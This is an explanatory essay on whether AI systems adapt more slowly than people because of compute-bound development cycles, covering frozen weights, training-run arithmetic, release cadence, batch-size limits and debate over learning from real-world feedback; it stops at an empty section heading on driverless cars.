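# Whether compute-bound development cycles make AI systems slower to adapt than people

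## The claim and the background it needs

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn almost everything they know before release. Most then stop learning until their developer trains a new version, whereas people keep learning as they go. Some conclude from this that AI systems adapt to new circumstances more slowly than people do, and that computing power, which training uses in enormous amounts, determines how slowly.

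Suppose a firm changes its refund procedure on a Monday so that any refund above 500 euros needs a second signature. A customer service employee reads the memo, asks a colleague one question and follows the new rule before lunch. The firm also uses an AI model to answer customers, and the new procedure does not change that model. The firm can include the memo in the text it sends the model with each request, and the model will then usually follow the rule for as long as the memo stays there. The rule becomes part of the model itself only if someone later trains the model on material that contains the rule. With an internal memo, this may never happen. The *Transparency Hub* of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists internet text, public and private datasets, synthetic data, user feedback and data that users have expressly released among the possible sources of training data for Claude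 Sonnet 5.5. A memo that the firm keeps to itself would not reach Anthropic through any of these sources.

User corrections often don't lead to lasting improvement. Someone patches the instructions and closes the ticket, but the same kind of mistake comes back later; a system can be no better on day 500 than on day one, according to *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, an article from Gradient Flow's newsletter for AI practitioners.

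### Weights, training and use

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. A weight might be -0.180 or 0.191, and even a specialist would struggle to tell from a list of weights what sort of model they belong to, as Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* points out. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article from an AI news site, gives an estimate of a trillion weights for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

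Training sets the weights, and it begins with pretraining. The developer runs a huge collection of text through the network, which has to predict each next word from the words before it. Where the prediction is off, an algorithm shifts the weights a little so that the error shrinks. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write this kind of learning as an optimisation problem, which in slightly simplified notation is

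θ* = arg min E[ L( f(x; θ), y ) ]

θ is the network's weights, x the input, y the target (here, the word that actually came next), f the network's output and L the size of the error. E is the average over all the data, and θ* is the weights that make this average as small as possible. For a leading model, searching for these weights takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

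A freshly pretrained model can continue a text well but is poor at following instructions. Developers therefore train it further, in large part by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer or carries out a task, the result receives a score, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring results more likely. People can supply the scores by ranking answers. In mathematics and programming, software can score results automatically by checking whether they are correct.

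Inference is the use of the finished model. In the notation above, θ stays fixed and only x changes. The context window limits how much text x can hold. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares it to a working memory, as distinct from the text used for training. Context windows have grown large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification page for the company's most capable model, gives 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a million for each of its current models. (A token is a word or part of a word, about 3.5 English characters for Claude, so a million tokens is about 3.5 million characters.) The refund memo fits easily, along with a good part of the firm's handbook. Researchers call the use of such material, with the model's weights unchanged, in-context learning. The material is lost when the session ends unless other software has stored it and supplies it again.

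### Why developers freeze the weights at release

It is mathematically possible to keep training a model after its release. Developers stop for several reasons, only some of which concern computing power.

One is testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order of work as training the model, freezing it, evaluating it and then deploying it. Because of the freeze, the public gets the same model that the testers examined, and their findings stay valid until the next version. If the weights kept changing, the test report would soon describe a model that nobody uses any more. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies the loss of certification, ahead of chip time, as the main constraint on learning after release. A released model gathers benchmark results, a red-team review (a deliberate search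 for harmful behaviour), integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all of which refer to one particular set of weights.

Customers also want a product that behaves the same from one day to the next. "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," said Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. Transformer raises the concern that a model that learned from every conversation would also learn from people trying to corrupt it. New training can also erase old abilities, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools), attributes the freezing of most agents to the cost and complexity of continual updates.

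The large suppliers keep to the rule quite strictly. Anthropic does not change the weights behind an existing model name; an updated version gets a new name. OpenAI does not let customers train GPT-6 Astra further. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as the end of the training data for that model, which was released on 1 September 2026. A rule that a firm introduced in July therefore could not have been in the weights, even if the firm had published it.

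There are exceptions. Google lets business customers train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to its frozen Gemini models. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) reports that the programming-tool company Cursor updates the model behind its Tab feature several times a day. Wilf-Townsend also writes that, as of December 2025, no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use.

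### What counts as adaptation

Adaptation is a lasting improvement on a new task, or in a new situation, that comes from experience with it. It is easily confused with three other things.

Capability is what a model can do on the day of its release. GPT-6 Astra may well know more consumer law than anyone in the firm's customer service, but it has still not adapted to anything in that firm. When a developer collects last year's failures and trains the next version on them, the product adapts even though no individual model does. This adaptation takes one development cycle, which runs from collecting data through training and testing to the release of a new version.

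How fast a model thinks is also different from how fast it adapts. Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens per second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. That is roughly 185 characters per second, faster than anyone can type, but a model that writes this fast can still repeat the same mistake for months.

Reasoning during inference doesn't change a model's weights, although it looks more like learning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until somebody grinds it and stays dry until somebody drowns it. A model without such reasoning answers "sugar cube", while a model with it considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them with the clues and correctly answers "coffee bean". In a new session,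 the model would have to work out the riddle again. Even within one conversation, the steps may not be kept. Anthropic's *Context windows* stated in mid-2026 that the company's service generally removed the reasoning text of earlier turns before the model produced the next one.

Adaptation matters because no training set covers everything that happens after release. Dupoux and colleagues argue that real-life data always contain rare cases missing from the training data and keep changing over time, so a larger training set cannot remove the mismatch between the two.

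### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument from development cycles to slow adaptation runs as follows.

1. Lasting adaptation requires new weights.
2. Weights change only in development cycles.
3. Compute (the computing power available for training) sets the length of those cycles.
4. People adapt faster than such cycles allow.

The conclusion is that AI systems adapt more slowly than people and will continue to until more or cheaper compute shortens their development cycles.

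Different people have argued for different parts of this argument. Dupoux and colleagues come close to premises 1, 2 and 4. They write that deployed models learn "essentially *nothing*", that human experts have to rebuild a model that doesn't suit its surroundings, and that children choose for themselves when to watch, try something out or ask. But they blame the assembly line of engineers and data scientists behind each model, which is a complaint about human labour and doesn't support premise 3. The Transformer article comes closer to the point about compute. It claims that to update a model, developers must retrain it on everything it has already learned plus the new material, which is expensive and slow.

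Premises 1, 2 and 4 are enough for the bare comparison, that AI systems adapt more slowly than people. Premise 3 is needed only for the claim that compute is the cause. If testing or data labelling set the length of a cycle instead, AI systems might still adapt more slowly, but buying more chips would not help. If lasting adaptation is possible without new weights, however, the length of the cycles hardly matters to the firm with the refund memo.

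### What would count against each premise

Whether lasting adaptation requires new weights depends partly on how learning is defined. Transformer treats learning as the updating of weights. That definition makes premise 1 true, but leaves open whether a system with fixed weights can start sending refunds with the right signatures. Gradient Flow counts any durable improvement that a deployed system draws from its own experience, whether it is stored in memory, revised instructions or weights. Under this definition, the premise can be false. A system with frozen weights would refute it by getting better at a task through its own attempts and keeping the gain in later sessions, without anyone re-entering the lesson by hand. *Memento-Skills* proposes such a system. The agent fetches a written skill from an outside library, applies it, and rewrites it based on the result. We would need to know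 how long the gains last and whether they extend to cases that the stored text does not spell out.

The word "cycle" is a weak point in Premise 2. If a nightly adjustment of a few weights counts as a development cycle, no evidence could contradict the premise, but the claim that people adapt faster than such cycles becomes much weaker. The argument therefore needs cycles in the ordinary sense, which take months and end in a new version. Products whose weights change within hours or days in response to use would count against the premise, and Cursor's Tab model is an obvious candidate. Research results are weaker evidence because they show what is possible, not whether anyone does it. In October 2026 Google Research described a method in which a model alternates between use and a scheduled "sleep", an offline phase in which it transfers recent information into its long-term weights. Search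 Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports good test results for the method but leaves open whether it will be used in a product.

Checking whether compute sets the length of a cycle would require a timetable showing how many weeks go to data collection, pretraining, reinforcement learning, testing and approval. Long stretches when something other than compute is holding up the work would count against the premise, as would a developer that doubled its computing capacity and released new versions no faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some reason to question the premise. It describes the training after pretraining as only moderately demanding in compute but highly demanding in labour, and it notes that developers keep large models current by further fine-tuning (additional training on selected data) without repeating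 the whole of pretraining. But it also acknowledges that public information on how the leading developers work is thin, and an outsider can rarely reconstruct such a timetable in full.

The refund memo example favors people because the memo contains only one rule and the employee already knows the job. Learning the job takes much longer. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* repeats a common remark among employers that new staff are not net productive for six months or more. This is hearsay, not measurement, but if it is roughly right, some human adaptation takes as long as the interval between two model versions. Premise 4 would be hard to defend if people regularly needed longer than a development cycle to reach a level that the new version then matched. A fair comparison would give people and AI systems the same task and material, record how long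 each takes to reach the same standard, and test both again some weeks later.

### A separate question about growth

Even a sound argument about how quickly AI systems adapt would not establish what limits the growth of their capability. A developer could increase capability quickly by releasing a markedly better model every few months, though none of them ever learned a customer's procedures. Another developer might sell a model that learns the refund rule in a morning but need years to build a stronger successor, and its progress in the meantime would depend on how much the model could learn on the job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel regards the lack of learning after release as a major bottleneck on the way to general intelligence. Assessing that view requires comparing how much capability would be gained if models learned in use with how much would be gained if new versions came out faster.

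## How long a development cycle takes, and what compute has to do with it

Anthropic describes the stages of one development cycle in its account of Claude Sonnet 5.5. The company removed duplicates from the data and classified it, pretrained the model, gave it "substantial post-training" (everything after pretraining) and chose safeguards based on its assessments. Developers seldom publish how long each step took, but the length of the main training run is public for a fair number of models, and most commercial developers announce a model's training data cutoff and release date.

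Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, lists training times going back to 2010. Training took 15 days for GPT-3 in 2020, 95 days for GPT-4, 100 days for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 90 days for xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. The compute used to train a leading model rose about seventeenfold between GPT-4 and Grok 3, from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers), but training still took about three months. Falcon-180B, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, used less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute but trained for 180 days. If compute alone determined training time, it would have finished in under three weeks.

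### The arithmetic of a training run

The missing quantity is the computing capacity that the developer puts to work:

run length = training compute / (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Speed is the peak number of operations a chip can do per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak achieved during training, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

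Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is Epoch AI's admittedly speculative estimate for Grok 4. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, does roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. With 200,000 such chips at 40% utilisation, the run takes

5 × 10²⁶ / (200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days.

With 400,000 chips it would take 36 days if utilisation didn't fall. Utilisation may well fall, though, because more chips have to exchange more data.

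Forty percent utilisation is also somewhat optimistic. In a comparison of research and training costs, Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35% for pretraining and only 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, because generating answers uses the chips less efficiently. At 25% utilisation, the run above takes 116 days. At 10%, which is plausible for reinforcement learning, the same number of operations would take 289 days. Shifting compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning can therefore lengthen a developer's cycle even if the chips and the total number of operations stay the same.

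Compute thus enters the formula twice, as the amount a developer wants to use and as the capacity it has available. More capacity shortens a run only if the developer doesn't also make the run bigger. Between GPT-4 and Grok 3, the leading developers used their extra capacity almost entirely for bigger runs. This weakens the premise that compute sets the length of a cycle, at least for pretraining, because a company with Grok 3's cluster could have trained a model of GPT-4's size in about a week.

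### The longest run worth doing

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains why training for years would be a mistake, even if developers can choose the length of a run. Suppose a developer has a fixed sum of money and wants the most capable model it can have by a deadline T. It buys its chips at time S and trains until T. If it buys later, it gets better chips for the same money but has less time to use them.

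Let g be the yearly rate at which the computing power per euro grows, and A the power that the developer's money would buy at time zero. The total compute by the deadline is then

C(S) = A · e^(gS) · (T − S)

The first part grows as the developer waits and the second part shrinks. To find the best starting time, one takes the derivative with respect to S and sets it to zero:

A · e^(gS) · [g(T − S) − 1] = 0, so T − S = 1/g

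The best run lasts 1/g years. If more time than that remains before the deadline, the developer gains by waiting.

Better algorithms have the same effect as better chips, because they let a developer reach the same result with fewer operations. In a later update of the calculation, Epoch AI estimates that chips improve 1.35 times a year for the same money and algorithms 3 times a year. As continuous growth rates, these are ln 1.35 ≈ 0.30 and ln 3 ≈ 1.10, which add up to g ≈ 1.40. The longest sensible run is then 1/1.40 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the rate at which algorithms improve is uncertain, with Epoch AI giving a range of 2 to 6 times a year.

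At these rates, waiting a month to start training makes a developer's money about 12% more productive. A developer that had planned to train for a year would lose a twelfth of its training time, about 8%, so it would gain by waiting. One that had planned a six-month run would lose a sixth, about 17%, and should start at once.

Effective compute changes fairly slowly with run length around the optimum. By the same formula, a three-month run that ends on the same deadline gets about two-thirds of the effective compute of an 8.6-month run, but the developer can collect data for another five and a half months before training starts. A developer that cares about fresh data may prefer the shorter run.

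The original article covers several versions of the problem, and the answer depends heavily on what improves while the developer waits. The table's estimates use older growth rates, including one for algorithms that comes from image recognition and is much slower than the rate in the update.

| What improves during the wait | Can new chips join a running job? | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
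| Chips | No | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | No | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | No | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | No | 6.5 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | Yes | 10.2 months |

### Do developers behave like this?

A developer can save the state of a half-trained model and continue on a larger or newer set of chips, as the table's last row assumes. Sevilla and colleagues show that a growing budget is then no reason to delay the start, and that with improving chips alone the limit goes back to 3.6 years. Algorithms are harder to replace halfway, because the developer fixes much of the method at the start. With both swappable chips and improving algorithms, a case the article has included since May 2026, the limit is 10.2 months. Epoch AI leaves budgets out of its main estimate because it thinks developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought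 chips during a run.

Engineers can also change methods during a run, but this makes training less efficient. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a system that played the computer game Dota 2, for 296 days according to Epoch AI's list, and its engineers changed the design along the way. When they trained a new system from scratch with the final design, it needed 20% of the training and won 98% of its games against the old one. Much of the original training had gone into carrying early design decisions forward, although the engineers would not have arrived at the final design without that run.

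Other assumptions are weaker. New generations of chips appear every year or two, so a developer that delays a three-month run by a few weeks will usually get the same chips. The chips also remain useful after the run, for training the next model or serving customers, but the calculation counts their whole price against one run. A developer that rents chips has good reason to wait until shortly before the deadline and then train briefly on a very large number of them. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their result does not cover this case.

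In 2023, student researchers compared the theory with 95 past training runs. The average run used chips that had come out about two and a half years earlier. Longer runs consistently got more compute for the money, which should not happen if developers were already choosing the most economical length. People who train models also told the students that they don't plan around future chips, because the jumps between generations are too hard to predict. The theory describes developers' decisions poorly. It did better as an upper limit on the length of a run, since the longest run in the data lasted six months and exceeded only the strictest version of the limit.

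This is roughly what one would expect from competing companies. Training for another two months gives a developer a somewhat better model, but a competitor may have taken its customers by then. This worry will usually end a run long before chip prices make stopping worthwhile. Hardware failures also favor shorter runs. According to Meta's logbook for its OPT model, which Sevilla and colleagues cite, engineers could not train for more than a day or two at a time on 128 machines before something broke and they had to repair it by hand.

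Training runs have nonetheless become longer. Epoch AI finds that training time grew by a factor of 1.4 a year among 38 language models released after 2020, each in the top five by compute at its release. It estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If the trend continues, the largest runs will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

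The date is uncertain because the flagship training runs of 2023 to early 2025 all lasted about three months, with no visible growth. If run length grew by a factor of 1.4 a year from Grok 3's 90 days in February 2025, it would not reach the limit until the spring of 2028. Faster progress in algorithms would also lower the limit, since a larger g means a smaller 1/g. The limit applies to how much compute a developer can gain by training for longer, so a company that reaches it can still build a larger model by using more chips.

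### Cadence and lag

How long a new fact takes to get into a model depends on the lag, which is the time from the end of data collection to the release, and on the cadence, which is the time between releases. A customer cannot infer this from the length of the training run.

Suppose a government changes the law on refunds on some random day. Call the cadence P months and assume for now that every release comes with newer data, so that data collection also ends every P months. The next cutoff is then on average P/2 months away. After the cutoff it takes another L months, the lag, until the model comes out. The average wait is

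L + P/2

More frequent releases can do very little to make a model more current. With a lag of six months and a release every two months, the average wait is 6 + 1 = 7 months. Releasing every month would cut the wait to 6.5 months, while halving the lag instead would cut it to 4.

Developers' documents give a fair idea of the lag between the end of a model's training data and its release. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5*, the model's training data ends in January 2026 and its release date was 9 June. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of GPT-6 Astra, which went to its first customers on 3 September, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The dates for OpenAI's next Astra model, GPT-6.2, are from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which collects them from the company's announcements and model pages. Where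 a developer names only a month, the table counts the lag from the end of that month.

| Model | Training data end | Release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | a little over 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | about 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | about 2 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 6 months |

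Two months is less than the three months that the big training runs of 2023 to 2025 took, not counting post-training or testing. Either Anthropic trained Fable 5.1 far faster than developers trained those earlier models, or it started before it had the last of the data. It could have added the newest material late in training, or continued from an existing model. The dates alone don't show which of these happened, but they do show that the cutoff need not mark the start of the work.

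The table also gives a reason to be careful with the formula, because a new release does not always come with much newer training data. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, but its data end only 18 days after its predecessor's. At Anthropic, several releases in a row have shared a cutoff. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which came out within eight weeks of each other. A customer who moved from one to the next got a more capable model with no more recent training data. TecAdmin gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, so an event from July was still missing from its training data four months later.

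P should therefore stand for the time between data cutoffs, which can be much longer than the time between releases. Cutoffs also come at irregular intervals, which lengthens the average wait because more events fall into the long gaps than into the short ones. Anthropic's larger models had cutoffs in August 2025 (Anthropic gives this month for Opus 4.5), January 2026, May 2026 (for Opus 5, according to Anthropic's comparison of models) and June 2026, so the gaps were five, four and one months. An event at a random moment in this period waited 2.1 months on average for the next cutoff, compared with 1.7 months if the cutoffs had been evenly spaced.

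The first of these models to follow each of the August, January and June cutoffs came out two to three months after it. The lag between cutoff and release and the gaps between cutoffs contribute about equally to an average wait of about four and a half months, and Anthropic would shorten that wait by roughly a month by halving either.

The wait of four and a half months for public facts is a best case. It assumes that the customer switches to the newest model on the day it comes out and that the model can learn a fact from one mention in its training data.

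### How releases can outpace training runs

Releases have become much more frequent since GPT-4. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of capability and records which model leads it. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. There were 17 leaders from then until June 2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 lasted longest, at 98 days. Some of the lead changes rest on differences too small to be statistically certain, and without them the times in the lead would be moderately longer. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the steps from one leader to the next have become smaller as well as more frequent.

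The lead has kept changing. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala counts 44 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, including small and cheap variants as well as flagships (*एआई की रेस हुई तेज*, 2026). OpenAI made 14 of them.

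How often the lead changes among many companies is weak evidence of how fast any one of them moves. If five developers each released two models a year, the lead could change ten times a year even though each developer took six months per model. According to the release dates in Epoch AI's table, Anthropic released five more Opus models in the 371 days after Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, an average of one every 74 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 in the 259 days after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, an average of one every 65 days. Both intervals are shorter than the roughly 90 days that a large training run took in the years for which figures exist, and post-training and testing add to that time.

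Companies can manage this by working on several versions at once. If each version takes six months and a company wants a release every two months, it needs three versions under way at any time. One team can test a version while another trains the next and a third runs small experiments to prepare the one after that. Epoch AI's cost estimates account for firms using a model's research compute several months before its release. Similarly, a new car leaves a factory line every minute or so, though each one takes many hours to build.

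Overlapping development cycles makes releases more frequent but doesn't shorten the lag for each one, and it takes up computing capacity. If three teams split the chips equally for runs of the same size, each run takes three times as long as it would with all the chips, according to the formula for run length. Compute therefore limits how many versions of a given size a developer can produce in a year, even where it does little to determine how long a single version takes.

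Developers can use less compute by keeping the pretrained model, usually called the base model, and training it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as ordinary practice. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek are consistent with it. The estimates are 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, 3.6 × 10²⁴ for V3.1 in August and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for V3.2 in December. If each total includes the compute already spent on the previous model, V3.1 required less than a tenth of the compute of a fresh start. Claude models with the same data cutoff may also share a base model, but the cutoff is weak evidence because a company can pretrain several models on the same data.

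Compute limits the frequency of releases much less when developers train an existing model further instead of starting from scratch. In the worked example above, a fresh run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP took 72 days. An update with a tenth of that compute would take about a week on the same chips, or about four weeks at the 10% utilisation of reinforcement learning. A developer that releases a new version every two months may therefore need far less than two months of computing for each one. Cycles for narrow products can be as short as a few hours.

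### The time it takes to get more chips

A developer can also add chips, but Epoch AI argues that larger expansions take longer. It estimates how much of the lead time, the time from planning a new model to deploying it, each kind of purchase would take. A company that needs less than 30 million dollars' worth of chips can rent them almost at once. Buying up to a billion dollars' worth takes about half a year, mostly for negotiation and delivery. At around 3 billion dollars, the company needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years. At 10 to 30 billion, it may also need a power plant, and the expansion takes two to three years. An investment of 300 billion would require new chip factories and take four to five years.

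As a rule of thumb, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. Investors add to the delay because few will fund a thousandfold expansion all at once. They prefer to fund a tenfold step and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next, so longer steps also make them wait longer for this information. Epoch AI uses OpenAI as an example, estimating that its stock of compute is worth over $15 billion and grows 2.2-fold a year. Simple extrapolation puts the stock at $1 trillion around 2030, but accounting for the longer lead times moves that date to around 2035.

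These figures are rough. xAI built Colossus, the data centre where it trained Grok 3, in 122 days, rather than the usual one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and better forecasts of a model's revenue could let investors commit earlier. Epoch AI considers it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months, but still expects a slowdown.

A developer that already owns a cluster can start another run the day the last one ends, so lead times do not directly delay the next release. Several model versions also share the cost and construction time of one data centre. Lead times matter when a developer wants each generation to be much bigger than the last. In the same article, Epoch AI expects that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two. If OpenAI's spending on compute grows 2.2 times a year and each dollar buys 1.35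 times as much computing as the year before, its capacity roughly triples each year. To grow training runs fivefold, the company would have to make up the remaining factor of about 1.7 a year. It can do so by giving training a larger share of its chips, which leaves a smaller share for experiments and customers, or by letting the runs get longer.

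## Delays that more compute does not remove

Even with unlimited chips, a training run would take time, because its steps have to follow one another. The formula for run length omits this limit, so it would give a length of zero. The developer would also have to wait for experience that no data set contains, and for testers to finish examining the new model. If these waits fill most of a development cycle, compute does not set its length and premise 3 is false.

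### Steps that have to follow one another

In each training step, the network processes a batch of text, and the algorithm computes the gradient, a list of values showing how a small change in each weight would change the error. The algorithm then uses the gradient to adjust the weights. The next step starts from the adjusted weights, so it cannot begin until the previous one ends. Developers can, however, divide a batch among many chips. Twice as many chips can process a batch twice as large in the same time, so the run gets through its text in half as many steps.

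This stops working at some point. The gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data, and a larger batch averages the noise away. Once the estimate is good, more text adds little, just as another ten thousand interviews hardly change a poll that already has ten thousand. The critical batch size is roughly where this happens. In 2018 McCandlish and colleagues described the pattern with a simple rule:

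S = S_min · (1 + B_crit / B)

Larger batches reduce the number of training steps needed to reach a given error, but only down to a minimum that even an infinitely large batch would require. Far below the critical batch size, doubling the batch almost halves the steps. At the critical batch size, the run takes twice the minimum number of steps. If a developer then uses ten times as many chips to make the batch ten times larger, the run takes only 45% fewer steps and processes five and a half times as much text.

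*Power Lines* (2025) gives the example of BERT, an early language model from Google, whose critical batch size it puts at about 12 million tokens. BERT's developers had used batches of 65,000 tokens for most of the training. Another team raised this to 4 million with a training method designed for large batches, and cut the training time from three days to 76 minutes. When the team later doubled the batch from 8.4 to 16.8 million tokens, past the predicted limit, training got no faster.

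For today's much larger runs, one can extrapolate. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted to their measurements:

B_crit = 22.91 · D^0.47

When D, the number of tokens in the whole run, is 15 trillion, the formula gives a critical batch size of about 36 million tokens. At that batch size, the run takes about 420,000 steps, or one every 18.5 seconds over 90 days. If unlimited chips cut each step to one second, the run would take about five days. Each step must take some time, because a batch has to pass through the network's layers in order and the chips have to combine their results before they update any weights.

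Five days may be too optimistic. The 2025 paper chose its batch sizes for experiments of up to 152 billion tokens, about a hundredth of the run above, and researchers use different thresholds for "critical". *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the limit directly while training two small open OLMo models. The limit was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off. If it levels off in very large runs too, the extrapolated 36 million tokens could be far too high. With a limit of 4 million tokens, the same run would take 3.75 million steps, or 43 days at one second each.

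Better methods can shorten the sequence. Because the limit is so low at first, the OLMo researchers started with small batches and enlarged them during training. The smaller model needed 43% fewer steps to reach a slightly lower error than in its original training run.

*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the number of training steps needed to reach a given error hardly depends on the size of the model but rises with the amount of text. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, ten times as much text takes about 3.4 times as many steps. If the formula also held for further training of an existing model, a small update on a billion tokens would take about 2,600 steps, or 43 minutes at one second per step, which the firm with the refund memo would hardly notice.

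Premise 3 therefore passes this test fairly well for pretraining. A developer could in principle save most of the time in a three-month run by using more chips on the same job, although developers have mostly chosen to run bigger jobs instead.

Reinforcement learning is harder to speed up, because each step includes the time the model needs for its attempts. A model writes one token at a time. Claude Opus 5 generates 52.8 tokens per second, so an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about half an hour. A thousand successive updates based on such attempts would take three weeks, however many attempts the developer runs in parallel. Faster chips would shorten this time, but not any time an attempt spends waiting for a customer to reply.

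### Learning that has to wait for the world

Waiting of this kind plays a large part in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a forecast by Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI. To estimate the probability that AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, they multiplied the probabilities of ten necessary developments and got 0.4%. They gave a 40% chance to one of the ten, finding a way for AGIs (artificial general intelligences) to learn faster than humans, and said this figure might be too high.

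Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from how people acquire skills, which is by trying something, seeing what happens and trying again. For demanding professions, this takes twenty to thirty years from birth. A machine that learned in the same way would have to deploy, gather data on the consequences, retrain and deploy again. More chips would shorten only the retraining. In their example, an AI chef that bakes a hundred soufflés and refines its technique after each one would need as long as a human cook. If such systems appeared shortly before 2043 and took as long as people to learn, the first AI chemists and lawyers would be ready around 2073.

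Developers could try several ways round the problem. They could build realistic simulations in which an AI system practises at high speed, but they would need them for a huge range of tasks. They could record people at work, with cameras or even body sensors, and pretrain on the recordings. They could also have many copies of a system practise in the real world at once and update a shared model. This last option wastes some experience, because a hundred copies that start baking soufflés at the same time could all follow the same bad recipe before the shared model is updated.

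Even if all this is right, it is not enough to support premise 4. An AI chef that takes as long as a human cook to make each soufflé would learn more slowly than the cook only if it learned less from each one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do believe this of the algorithms they knew. They also point out that developers could save the AI equivalent of a school leaver and send copies to study different subjects at the same time, an advantage that people lack.

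Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), thought the 40% was far too low. He argued that people learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years and learn to operate an unfamiliar machine in tens of hours. Developers can run tens of thousands of copies of a system in parallel, and he thought it extremely likely that 10,000 copies would cut the time needed at least tenfold.

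He also made a more pessimistic calculation. Extrapolating from existing reinforcement learning algorithms, he assumed that a system needs about 10,000 episodes in sequence, with a large number of copies practising in each. If an episode lasts an hour, then

10,000 × 1 hour ≈ 417 days, or about 14 months.

Christiano considered this conservative, because it is hard to think of a physical task that gives no useful feedback for an hour. He suggested another way for AI systems to learn research and development, which people can do after about twenty years of experience. AI systems run about ten times faster than people, so they could get the equivalent experience in two years without learning in parallel, provided their practice environments also ran ten times faster.

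Like the text in a large batch, the copies in this calculation make each update more reliable but cannot replace the next update. The total time therefore depends on how many rounds must follow one another and how long each takes. 10,000 rounds take five weeks if feedback arrives after five minutes, but 27 years if it arrives after a day. The hundred soufflés are a mild case, because at an hour each they take about four days of nonstop baking, and a kitchen with more ovens could try many variations in every round.

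Sanders accepted nearly all of this but expected contact with the real world to remain a bottleneck. He replied that chess and Go are unusually easy to practise because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and determine at once who has won. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, played 44 million games in nine hours. In driving, simulations leave out part of what happens on real roads, so companies have to drive fleets of cars millions of miles. They also need people to judge the results, because they cannot let the cars learn by crashing. Sanders also struggled to imagine how thousands of copies of an AI could practise teaching real children to swim.

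He saw no insurmountable barrier and was open to a figure higher than 40%. He also explained that the figure depended on when AGI was invented. A system invented in 2023 would have had twenty years to learn before the deadline, while one invented in 2038 would have had only about four. The estimate therefore partly reflects how late AGI arrives and is not a general measure of how slowly machines learn.

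### Driverless cars as a test case

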